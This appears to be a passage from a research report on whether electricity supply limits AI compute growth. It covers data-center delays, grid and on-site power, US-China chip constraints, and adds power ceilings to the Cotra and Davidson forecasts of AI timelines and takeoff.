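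Microsoft could therefore solve its power shortage by spending money, but not quickly. In late 2025, some of its chips sat idle for lack of power, and fewer probably would have if the company had kept building data centers.

### Delayed sites and build times

In April 2026, several news sites reported that about half of the American data centers due that year faced delay or cancellation. The market-intelligence firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW to open in 2026. Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled* attributes the problem mainly to shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries. *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) also cites shortages of cash and helium, and opposition from neighbors.

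In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis (2026) traced the cancellation claim to an April 1 Bloomberg article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Bloomberg had not led with the claim, but other outlets put it in their headlines within days. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that analysts should check each project's filings instead of repeating the claim.

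SemiAnalysis expected developers to add 21 GW in 2026, nearly twice Sightline's total of 12 GW. The difference affects how we judge Epoch AI's 2024 study, whose central growth rate implies about 8 GW of new American data centers of all kinds that year. If half of Sightline's total came late, the country would add only 6 GW, less than the study implies, while SemiAnalysis's figure is far above it. The growth in chip sales and in the largest sites fits the higher figure better, but there could still be many delays at smaller sites.

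Utilities have delayed power to some customers. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a utility that promises 500 MW by 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. The customer may already have committed a large sum, while the utility often pays no penalty.

They also expected the shortage to get worse. By their estimate, power companies add only about 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on at peak hours, and factories and other customers need some of it. They found spare capacity close to zero in mid-2026 and expected it to turn negative in 2027. Gas plants in advanced construction would add less than 10 GW in each of 2026 and 2027, which they considered too little to change this. If they are right, the record up to 2026 includes the last years in which developers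 could draw on spare grid capacity.

Short build times at some large sites suggest that power was not the limit there. Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in early September 2025 and about 280,000 H100 equivalents by mid-October, less than eight months after Epoch AI's first record of the site. Abilene took about 15 months from the start of construction to its first computing. These dates can be off by months, because Epoch AI estimates them from permits and satellite images and by default assumes that a building starts working 150 days after its roof is finished.

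These sites are also a biased sample. Developers choose places where they can get power quickly, and a project still in a seven-year wait for a utility won't appear yet in a list of finished data centers. xAI went to unusual lengths for speed, building Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the state line, and putting its power plant on the Mississippi side. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit because they were temporary. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines, while opponents challenged the earlier exemption in federal court.

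Data centers that generate their own power can still face delays. Stargate's New Mexico site had trouble with its air permits and its gas pipeline, and Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less. The Shackelford County site was close to opening in September 2026 with more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2.1 GW in total.

### What buyers would pay and what they paid

If power is what keeps a company from running more AI, the company should also be willing to pay much more than the usual electricity price to get power sooner.

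In *Bits-to-Watts*, Billimoria and Byers (2026) propose measuring the "value of compute load", the highest electricity price at which a computer is still worth running. They infer it from the hourly prices that cloud companies charge to rent computers whose power use is known. They applied the method to more than 75 types of rented computer, mostly those with AI chips, and found that the values varied widely by region, time of day and how reliable the service had to be.

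The same reasoning works for a whole site. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing. Dividing that by the electricity a constant gigawatt uses in a year gives:

$100 billion ÷ 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours = $11.40 of revenue per kilowatt-hour

Data centers pay about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The revenue figure is a best case, however. Three months earlier, SemiAnalysis had written of "tens of billions" per gigawatt at Anthropic. Much of the industry's computing also goes to research and training, which bring in no revenue directly.

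As a cautious estimate, suppose a gigawatt of data-center capacity earns $10 billion a year. Each year, the servers cost about $3 billion and the building about $0.6 billion if it lasts 15 years. That leaves $6.4 billion, or 73 cents per kilowatt-hour, before paying staff and researchers. The company could therefore pay about eight times the normal electricity price and still break even on the site.

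Companies actually pay much closer to the normal price. An on-site plant for a gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, and Holbrook and colleagues describe paying twice the usual cost for faster power as an easy decision. Revenue of $100 billion a year would cover the cost of the plant in 18 days, and $10 billion a year would cover it in six months.

There are two explanations for such a large gap. One is that utilities sell power at regulated prices and connect customers in order, so a company can't simply outbid others for a place on the grid. Power can then be very scarce while its price stays low. The other is that buyers have good alternatives and never need to pay the maximum.

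The market for on-site equipment supports the second explanation, at least for wealthy companies. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers in 2025 and 22 a year later. Firm orders for AI sites had reached 75 GW by September 2026, including about 20 GW in the second quarter. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that getting around the shortage of large turbines had "proved far easier than many had feared". Buyers had also made this easier by accepting more interruptions. Meta aims for 99% availability at many of its AI data centers, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year, and these sites have no backup generators.

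Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site generation to supply only about 3 GW of American computing by the end of 2026, and some of the equipment on order will go to projects that fail. Most requested start dates were in 2027 and 2028, compared with about 2030 for many grid connections. Paying for on-site generation seems to have shortened the wait for power by two or three years, but not eliminated it.

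We also can't conclude from the value of a running gigawatt that power is the only scarce input. A gigawatt earns that revenue only when it has chips, and Billimoria and Byers estimate what electricity is worth to someone who already has the computers. A company with a powered building but no chips to put in it would gain nothing from another gigawatt that year, and the same revenue would measure how much it would pay for chips.

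### Shortages of chips in 2026

Chips were also hard to get. Amazon said in its first-quarter 2026 results that its Trainium2 AI chip was largely sold out and customers had reserved nearly all of the newer Trainium3 (Mytton, *AI data center energy in 2026*). Customers would have little reason to reserve so many chips if they expected to have nowhere to run them.

In an interview broadcast on the technology show TBPN on February 5, 2026, a host asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether chips or energy was the bigger bottleneck. According to the transcript, TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026), he answered, "It goes back and forth", and said that it was chips again for now and may be different at other times. He is often cited, however, for the view that chips are the first limit and energy comes later. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a summary published the day after the interview,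 reports him as saying that chips were the constraint at the time and that energy would probably take over by 2027. The transcript does not include the 2027 date or a prediction that energy will be next.

Altman's emphasis changed within months. The description of an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), lists energy as "the binding constraint to chip-building". In February he wanted society to pay for more silicon wafer factories, though he thought ordinary market forces might solve the problem. His company buys both chips and power, so he gains from more supply of either, but his answer fits the other evidence well. If companies order chips and sites to arrive together, whichever is late becomes the constraint until the next delivery.

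Money was a third possible limit. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of five large technology companies to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But it concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

### The dispute over power

CSIS makes the strongest claim that power was the limit, calling electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Its paper starts from this premise and supports it with the long waits in Virginia, xAI's expensive rented generators and the lack of growth in dependable generating capacity. These are good reasons to think that power delayed particular sites, but they don't show how much more computing the country would have had with unlimited power, because the paper doesn't compare the supply of power with the supply of chips.

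Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck, but attributes this to the process for connecting data centers and power plants to the grid rather than to an energy shortage. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused half the time in 2024, and investors want to build far more plants than grid operators have approved. The magazine's preferred remedy is to auction places in the connection queue so that the most valuable projects connect first.

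That explanation fits 2023 better than 2026. In PJM, about 57 GW of power projects had finished their studies and received or signed connection agreements by June 2026, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. But since 2020, developers there have canceled about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, mainly because of permitting problems, equipment delays and financing. Faster connection studies would not have solved these problems. Spare capacity outside peak hours helps only data centers that can cut their demand at the peak.

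Epoch AI disagrees with both about how much power matters. Its December 2025 essay by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, is subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that a government program pooling the country's computing could reach about 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, and that power would not be a bottleneck compared with chips "for a while".

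This need not contradict Epoch AI's 2024 finding that power was likely to be the first limit, because that finding took the utilities' plans at the time as given.

The evidence from 2026 favors Epoch AI's view for the richest companies over two or three years. Those companies found power outside the normal grid process, at a price that was small next to the value of the computing. CSIS's view is more accurate for a single site that needs a utility connection next year, and for developers who can't raise about $5 billion per gigawatt before they have a customer. Lenders want a customer first, customers want a credible date, and the date depends on equipment that the developer needs money to reserve.

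Nobody has measured how much faster AI computing would have grown without power delays. It grew very fast despite them, so power was at most a partial limit through 2026. Power could limit growth more from 2027, when spare grid capacity runs out and the on-site projects have to supply the electricity.

### China, with more power and fewer chips

China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States, but American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. If electricity were the main limit on AI computing, Chinese sites should have an advantage.

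Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. In November 2026 it had about 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents. It had 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100 equivalent, compared with roughly 0.8 at Colossus 2, so it gets less than half as much computing from each watt.

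Less efficient chips partly offset an advantage in electricity supply. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and be harder to connect.

Huawei did not build faster than American companies. Workers started clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building opened 20 months later with 42 MW. A second opened in May 2026 and a third in August. Epoch AI found that a building there usually takes about two years from the start of work on its shell to nearly full operation. According to one report, about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are occupied. A chip shortage would leave racks empty, but new buildings also take time to fill.

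The chip shortage is partly due to a limited supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need to work at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. That gap should narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's lead in computing per unit of memory should widen from almost threefold to ninefold.

Horinger is only one site, and not China's largest. Epoch AI's data put Alibaba's Zhangbei data center at about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, but that is only about a ninth of Colossus 2. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

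CFR also estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029, and could build some of the world's largest AI data centers. If each H200 needs 1.7 kilowatts, the figure for the H100, those chips would need about 5 GW, so the estimate assumes that China could quickly find at least that much power for them.

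## How much a power limit changes compute and takeoff results

The three cases below add a power limit to the older models to estimate how much it changes their results. Neither Cotra nor Davidson did this, so the calculations are original to this report. They are rough because they combine the forecasters' inputs with later figures on power.

### Adding a ceiling to the equation

The older models calculate compute by multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar. With a power limit, the largest training run is the smaller of what the developer can buy and what the developer can run:

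physical compute = the smaller of (dollars × FLOP per dollar) and (power × run length × achieved FLOP per joule)

To include a power limit, a forecast can take the smaller of two terms, the compute that money can buy and the compute that the power supply can run, and multiply it by software quality to get effective compute. If the power term is larger, the old forecast doesn't change. If it is smaller, extra spending adds no usable hardware until the power supply grows. A forecaster who also expects a chip shortage can add a third term for the chips manufacturers can deliver.

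Lost compute translates into lost time through the growth rate:

years lost = log(unlimited compute ÷ limited compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose a developer's compute would have grown fourfold a year, but a power shortage leaves it with a quarter of the compute it could have bought. The developer is then one year behind, because without the shortage it would have had that much compute a year earlier.

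The delay stays at one year only if compute goes on growing fourfold. If power holds growth below that, the developer falls further behind:

delay added per calendar year = 1 − log(limited growth factor) ÷ log(unlimited growth factor)

With twofold growth instead of fourfold, every calendar year adds half a year of delay.

### Case 1: the biological anchors path

Cotra's inputs give a largest training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Over the next five years, the price of compute halves twice and spending rises 5.7-fold, so the largest run in 2030 is about 23 times larger, at 9 × 10^27 FLOP. Under the assumptions Epoch AI used for its own 2030 run, this would take 0.26 GW over 216 days, or about 0.55 GW over 100 days. xAI's first Memphis site already needed about 0.3 GW in March 2025.

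Cotra's run would be possible even under a pessimistic power limit. Epoch AI calculated that a single campus of 1 to 5 GW could support 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, and her run is just below the bottom of that range. The central estimate for a run spread over several sites is 8 GW, about 30 times what her run needed.

Cotra's projected training run for 2040 would need about 6 GW, so the power requirement on her path grows about 37% a year during the 2030s. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that American AI power would grow 47% a year up to 2030. If supply kept growing at that rate through the 2030s, it would stay ahead of her requirement. Including a power limit would therefore hardly have moved her median date.

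Her 2022 correction to the price of compute reduces the margin. With 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025 and the same budget, the 2030 training run reaches about 8.6 × 10^28 FLOP and needs 2.5 GW. This is still well under 8 GW but above 2 GW, the low end of Epoch AI's range for a distributed run.

Power became important mainly because spending grew faster than Cotra assumed. In her forecast, spending on the largest training run grows 1.4-fold a year after 2025, and physical compute grows about 1.9-fold. Epoch AI measured annual growth of about 2.5-fold in spending and 4.1-fold in compute. Faster spending growth accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference in compute growth, and cheaper compute and longer runs account for the rest.

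Company budgets have since grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals cover all of the companies' computing, including work for customers, rather than a single training run. But a forecaster who had put such growth into Cotra's equation in 2020 would soon have reached runs that needed several gigawatts.

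### Case 2: fourfold growth a year

Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible in 2030. If power stops the developer there, while chip production would allow 9 × 10^29, the shortage costs a factor of 4.5. At fourfold growth a year, the delay is:

log(4.5) ÷ log(4) = 1.1 years

This loss applies to a developer that can afford all the chips it could get. The fourfold trend reaches only 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, so a developer that stays on the trend loses nothing by then. The table repeats the calculation for other points in Epoch AI's power range, including 8 GW, which would support 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP.

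| Largest run that power allows, in FLOP | Loss against the chip limit of 9 × 10^29 | Loss against the trend of 2 × 10^29 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^28 | 45-fold, 2.7 years | 10-fold, 1.7 years |
| 2 × 10^29 | 4.5-fold, 1.1 years | None |
| 2.8 × 10^29 | 3.2-fold, 0.8 years | None |
| 2 × 10^30 | None | None |

Compute grows so quickly that a hundredfold uncertainty about power creates less than three years of uncertainty about timing. The chip limit is also uncertain, ranging from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. At the low end, chips would limit a training run before power did. At the high end, a developer with power for only 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 2.3 years behind what chip supply allowed, assuming it could pay for that many chips.

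The delay could keep growing after 2030. If AI power grew 47% a year and chips became 28% more efficient each year, the compute that power allows would grow 1.9-fold a year. The trend is fourfold growth a year, so each calendar year would add a little over half a year of delay. If new power plants take three to five years to start running, as Epoch AI expected, a developer who waited until 2030 to order them would lose another 1.6 to 2.7 years in the meantime, while one who ordered them in 2026 might lose almost nothing.

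Figures from 2026 make the central estimate of lost compute look too high. If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, 8 GW supports about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. By the end of 2025, American AI power had also grown perhaps twice as much as the study projected. Doubling the 8 GW would allow a training run of more than 10^30 FLOP, which is above the median chip limit. But that limit comes from the same study, and chip production has also grown quickly, so the power and chip limits may have risen together.

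### Case 3: the Full Takeoff Model

In the simple version of Davidson's model, effective compute in the largest run grows by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, including better software. The largest AI sites have since grown as fast with no contribution from software:

2.3 (power) × 1.4 (efficiency) = 3.2-fold a year, or 0.51 orders of magnitude

Dividing Epoch AI's trend in site computing capacity by its trend in site power gives almost the same efficiency figure, so the figure is not independent evidence. Either way, a power limit that lets the largest site grow as fast as it did from 2024 to 2026 would not slow Davidson's simple takeoff.

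His assumptions about investment explain why. Davidson guessed that worldwide spending on AI chips would double about every three years once investors had recognized the value of advanced AI. He based this on semiconductor revenue, how long chip factories take to build, and how fast munitions production grew in wartime. He also expected FLOP per dollar to double about every three years at first. Under these assumptions, the computing capacity of each year's new chips would grow about 1.6-fold a year. The power they need would grow only 13% a year if chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, or 24% if it improves by 28%. Epoch AI's chip-sales figures show computing capacity growing 2.5-fold a year.

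The next table shows how long it would take to cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude at several rates of growth in physical compute. One column uses his rate for software, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. The other uses 0.27, based on experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, software improved 44-fold in six years, or about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year.

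| Growth of physical compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Takeoff with Davidson's software rate | Takeoff with faster software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site: power 2.3-fold, efficiency 1.4-fold | 0.51 | 6.2 years | 5.1 years |
| New AI chips worldwide: 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 7.5 years | 5.9 years |
| AI power up 47%, efficiency 1.4-fold | 0.31 | 8.9 years | 6.8 years |
| None | 0 | About 30 years | About 15 years |

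Slowing power growth from 2.3-fold to 47% a year lengthens takeoff by 2.7 years with Davidson's software rate and by 1.7 years with the faster rate. Even the slow case comes out close to the eight years in his original simple result, so a modest limit on power would mostly cancel the growth he hadn't expected. None of these figures includes AI's help with research.

The full model includes AI's help in improving software, and crosses a median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude in about three years, or 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. This example assumes that 0.51 of that yearly growth comes from physical compute and 0.59 from software that AI has helped to improve. If power growth then drops to 47% a year and nothing else changes, takeoff lasts 3.6 years, about eight months longer.

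The largest training run at a site grows at the same rate as the site's capacity, as long as training takes a constant share of that capacity. If the share falls from all of the site to a third, the largest run is a third as large as it would have been, a loss of about a year of growth. A developer can also combine several sites for a run larger than any one of them could support.

The growth of the largest sites may also be slowing. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 list of planned data centers, the largest site at the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which is due to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents then. That is about three times Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026, and implies growth of 2.6-fold, or 0.42 orders of magnitude, a year. A developer may still announce a larger site for the same date.

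### Why forecast dates move less than compute

AI timelines depend on effective compute, which includes software progress that continues even when the power supply stops growing. The yearly growth factor in the delay rule should therefore include software. A 4.5-fold shortfall in compute causes a delay of 1.1 years if effective compute grows fourfold a year, but only about 0.6 years if it grows 10.7-fold, the estimate from later data in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective. If physical compute accounts for a factor of four in that estimate, software contributes the remaining factor of about 2.7. At that rate, software alone would make up for the shortfall in a year and a half, with no growth in physical compute.

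Power also matters less because the amount of compute needed for transformative AI is so uncertain. Cotra's estimates of it span more than 20 orders of magnitude, while a factor of 4.5 is about two-thirds of one. Raising the estimated requirement by two orders of magnitude delays the forecast date much more than adding a plausible power limit.

AI developers can also take over compute that already has power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they bought or rented the rest, their combined compute would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 5 without any new power plants, equivalent to about a year of fourfold annual growth. They could probably get only part of the rest, because they would have to outbid companies such as Google and Meta, which own much of it and train their own AI models.

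### Early and late in a takeoff

A power shortage probably matters least at the start of takeoff, when a developer may still be able to enlarge its biggest training run by reassigning chips that already have power. Growth in demand at that stage is also closer to what power companies have been planning for.

Demand for chips could then rise very quickly. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Companies would want chips both to train better models and to run more copies of existing ones. Electrical transformers and turbines would still take years to arrive, because AI that does cognitive work can speed up design and paperwork much more easily than manufacturing and construction.

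The delay caused by a power limit depends on how fast developers want compute to grow. If they want it to grow fourfold a year and power allows only 3.2-fold, they fall behind by about two months each year. If AI becomes so valuable that they want tenfold growth, they fall behind by six months each year under the same limit, three times as much.

In a three-year takeoff, most of the available power would come from equipment ordered before takeoff began or in its first year, because large gas plants take about five years to come online and even on-site generators often take one or two.

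Running trained AI systems could become the larger problem. In Davidson's model, a shortage of computing to run AI rarely held back automation, but the model had no power limit. The human brain may do about 10^15 operations a second, which is about the rated speed of one H100. A billion AIs of that size would need a billion H100 equivalents. At 0.55 kilowatts each, the figure Dean expected for 2027, they would draw 550 GW, more than the average output of all American power plants in 2025. Better software might reduce this a great deal, but Epoch AI found in May 2026 that users' requests were already growing faster than the computing capacity to serve them.

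Developers who see takeoff coming can order power in advance. In Davidson's model, investors start spending heavily once AI can automate 6% of tasks, before takeoff begins at 20%. AI companies had ordered about 75 GW of on-site generation by September 2026, which suggests that something like this early spending has already happened. If they keep ordering ahead of demand, the late shortage could be mild. But they would have to order for tenfold growth before they had the revenue to justify it, and a company that overestimated demand would be left paying for idle plants.

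Better chips might also relieve a late shortage. Davidson guesses that fully automated hardware research could go about 100 times faster even with no additional laboratories or equipment. If that research produced chips that did ten times as much work per watt, the same power plants would support ten times as much computing. Manufacturers would still have to mass-produce the new chips, which might require new or refitted factories. Efficiency could also approach the physical limit of today's chip technology, which Ho and colleagues put at about 200 times the H100's level.

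### Acceleration through software alone

If AI can improve its own software quickly enough, takeoff might not need much more power at all. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers progress after AI has fully automated software research, with the amount of hardware fixed. The result depends on a quantity called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

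If r is above 1, each improvement in software adds enough research capacity to make the next one come faster. In Davidson's illustrative curves, software then improves explosively within five to eight months, too soon for anyone to build a power plant. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's research capacity, so progress slows and more computing and power become important again.

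Past data may exaggerate r because some algorithms help more at larger scale. In an invented example, a new algorithm improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If its benefit is measured after years of growth in compute, the estimate will include gains that a developer short of power could not get. Davidson thinks the error is small if companies measure their progress every few months. In an example with made-up numbers, the gain over a year is threefold by the usual method but 2.5-fold if compute is held at the previous year's level.

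Software research also needs computing for experiments, which makes it vulnerable to a power limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Halving the compute for experiments slows software progress by 27%, and cutting that compute by a factor of 4.5 slows progress by half. In the second case, 3.4 times as much research labor would restore the original pace, although AI researchers also need compute.

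The earlier estimate for the full model, in which slower power growth extended a three-year takeoff to 3.6 years, assumed that software progress was unaffected. If compute for experiments falls behind as much as compute for the largest training run, and Greenblatt's exponents are right, takeoff lasts about 4.8 years. The effect could be smaller, because a company can cut other uses of compute to protect its experiments, or larger, because slower software progress delays the arrival of AI systems that can do research and speed up the next stage.

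The same exponents cast doubt on a takeoff through software alone. In 2023, Davidson estimated from limited data that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of software quality, so r was about 1.25. But spending on both researchers and computing had been growing. If computing stays fixed and only labor grows, the relevant figure is 1.25 × 0.55, or 0.69, below the threshold of 1. With an r of 2, it would be 1.1, just above the threshold. The estimates of r and the exponents are too uncertain to establish whether the true figure is above or below 1.

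Evidence from Anthropic shows that AI can speed up research a lot while computing is also growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated the company and found that its models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that this required AI to speed up the researchers' work about tenfold, close to the staff's informal estimate of 12-fold. The speedup has to be this large because, in her calculation, labor is only one of the inputs to software progress, and software is only one of the inputs to better AI.

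METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would have expanded its research computing as its researchers became more productive. If he is right, part of the acceleration that seems to come from software required more chips and power. METR withheld most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't easily decide between the two figures. Neither figure measures what would have happened if Anthropic's computing had stopped growing.

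### OpenAI's pretraining data

Another set of figures, from OpenAI, covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before developers train it to be useful. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the models' log-perplexity, or loss, which measures how badly they predict text, so lower values are better. The results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes these results for METR.

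Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. Growth in effective compute may not have sped up by the same factor, because converting loss into compute requires a curve relating the two for OpenAI's models.

Power at the largest AI sites kept growing at roughly its earlier pace during those months, which suggests that training can improve suddenly without an equally sudden increase in power. A forecaster who looked only at power would have missed the improvement. Better algorithms or better use of chips a company already had could explain it.

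gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, argues for a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw writes, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing that had become available in the meantime. On this account the fast decline is mostly a company catching up. It could not continue for long without new chips and power, because a developer can use up a backlog only once.

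The earlier part of the record fits that explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact. The post doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of data.

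Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. That stage also uses power, as does running the finished models. METR's result is good evidence that progress can speed up for a few months on roughly the power already available. It is much weaker evidence that a takeoff lasting several years could happen without more power, because METR plotted loss against release dates rather than the compute used for each model.

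## What the omission shows about how the models are built

A power limit barely changes Cotra's dates, and it lengthens Davidson's three-year takeoff by perhaps eight months to two years. But neither model could have shown a delay of any length caused by limited power, because both represent every physical input to computing with a single number, FLOP per dollar.

### One price for every input

Written out, that number combines several prices:

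cost per FLOP = (chips × chip price) + (power × power price) + (buildings × building price)

Each quantity is the amount needed for one FLOP. Dividing a budget by the cost per FLOP gives the compute that the budget buys, assuming that no price rises as the developer buys more.

That assumption is fair for a small buyer. The most expensive training run of 2020 cost a few million dollars, far too little to affect the price of chips or electricity. A $100 billion run would be large enough to affect both. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing faster than the world's total AI computing has grown, but that their growth will depend more directly on total production once they use a much larger share of it.

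A forecaster who watched only the price of electricity could also miss a shortage of grid connections. Joining the queue for a connection is essentially free, according to Works in Progress, so a shortage mostly makes the wait longer.

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, put a price on the wait for power. They take the cost of each kilowatt-hour and add the value of the computing a developer loses while the power supply is under construction. They compare a grid connection, off-grid gas, and two off-grid designs with solar panels and batteries across the continental United States. The better solar design, which distributes direct current, is rarely the cheapest on energy cost alone. Their figures imply that it averages roughly 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than four times what data centers usually pay. But once they count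 the lost computing, it is the cheapest in 85% of locations, or 55% if developers can get gas plants sooner. The ranking depends on the value they assign to an hour of computing, but this method would let a model keep a single price and still include delays.

The price per FLOP also leaves out location. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) points out that with better hardware, data centers still need large blocks of connection capacity at particular places on the grid.

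### Testing the cost-share argument

One test of the argument that electricity is too cheap to matter is its cost relative to hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that gas plants and their electricity would add 20% to hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030. The percentage doubles because the hardware cost of each unit of computing falls to an eighth over six years, while the power needed falls only to a quarter.

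The 20% is too low as a lifetime cost because it includes only about $2,000 of electricity per H100. That covers one training run of 270 days; the earlier statement that it covers the chip's whole life was wrong. Five years of electricity at 1.7 kilowatts and Epoch AI's price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $12,700. Adding $4,000 for the chip's share of a plant with carbon capture brings the total to $16,700, or 56% of the chip's price. Without carbon capture, the total is about $8,200, or 27%. Both totals assign the plant's full cost to one generation of chips, although the plant would outlast them. If the share doubles by 2030, it reaches 55% to 110%.

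Even the highest figure would not matter much in a long-term forecast. If spending on training grows 2.5-fold a year, a developer paying 110% more reaches the same compute about ten months later. The cost-share argument therefore holds even if electricity costs several times more than forecasters thought. Its weakness is Epoch AI's condition that developers can keep adding power at the current price.

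### Why a small share can matter a lot

Hulten's theorem, from 1978, is a formal version of the cost-share argument. In an economy with efficient markets, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to that industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales equal to 4% of GDP becomes 1% less productive, total output falls by 0.04%.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that the theorem is reliable only for small changes. Walmart and electricity production, for example, each have sales of about 4% of American GDP, so the theorem implies that losing a large part of either would do equal damage. Losing electricity would do more, because most businesses can't operate without it, while Walmart's shoppers can go to another store. For large changes, the damage depends on how easily buyers can replace what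 they have lost.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose power is 10% of the cost of computing, and chips and everything else are 90%:

compute = (0.9 × chips^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.1 × power^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Chips, power and compute all equal 1 when the developer gets everything it planned for. When σ is 1, the formula becomes chips^0.9 × power^0.1, and extra chips can make up for missing power fairly well. As σ approaches 0, compute approaches the smaller of the two inputs, so extra chips can't make up for missing power. If σ is 0.5 and the developer gets all its chips but half its power, compute is 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.91, a loss of 9%. The table shows the loss in other cases.

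| Elasticity of substitution | Power 5% short | Power 50% short | Power 75% short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 9% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 20% | 56% |
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 75% |

Multiplying power's 10% share by a 5% shortage gives 0.5%, which is about right in every row but the last. The method is badly wrong when the shortage is large and the elasticity is low.

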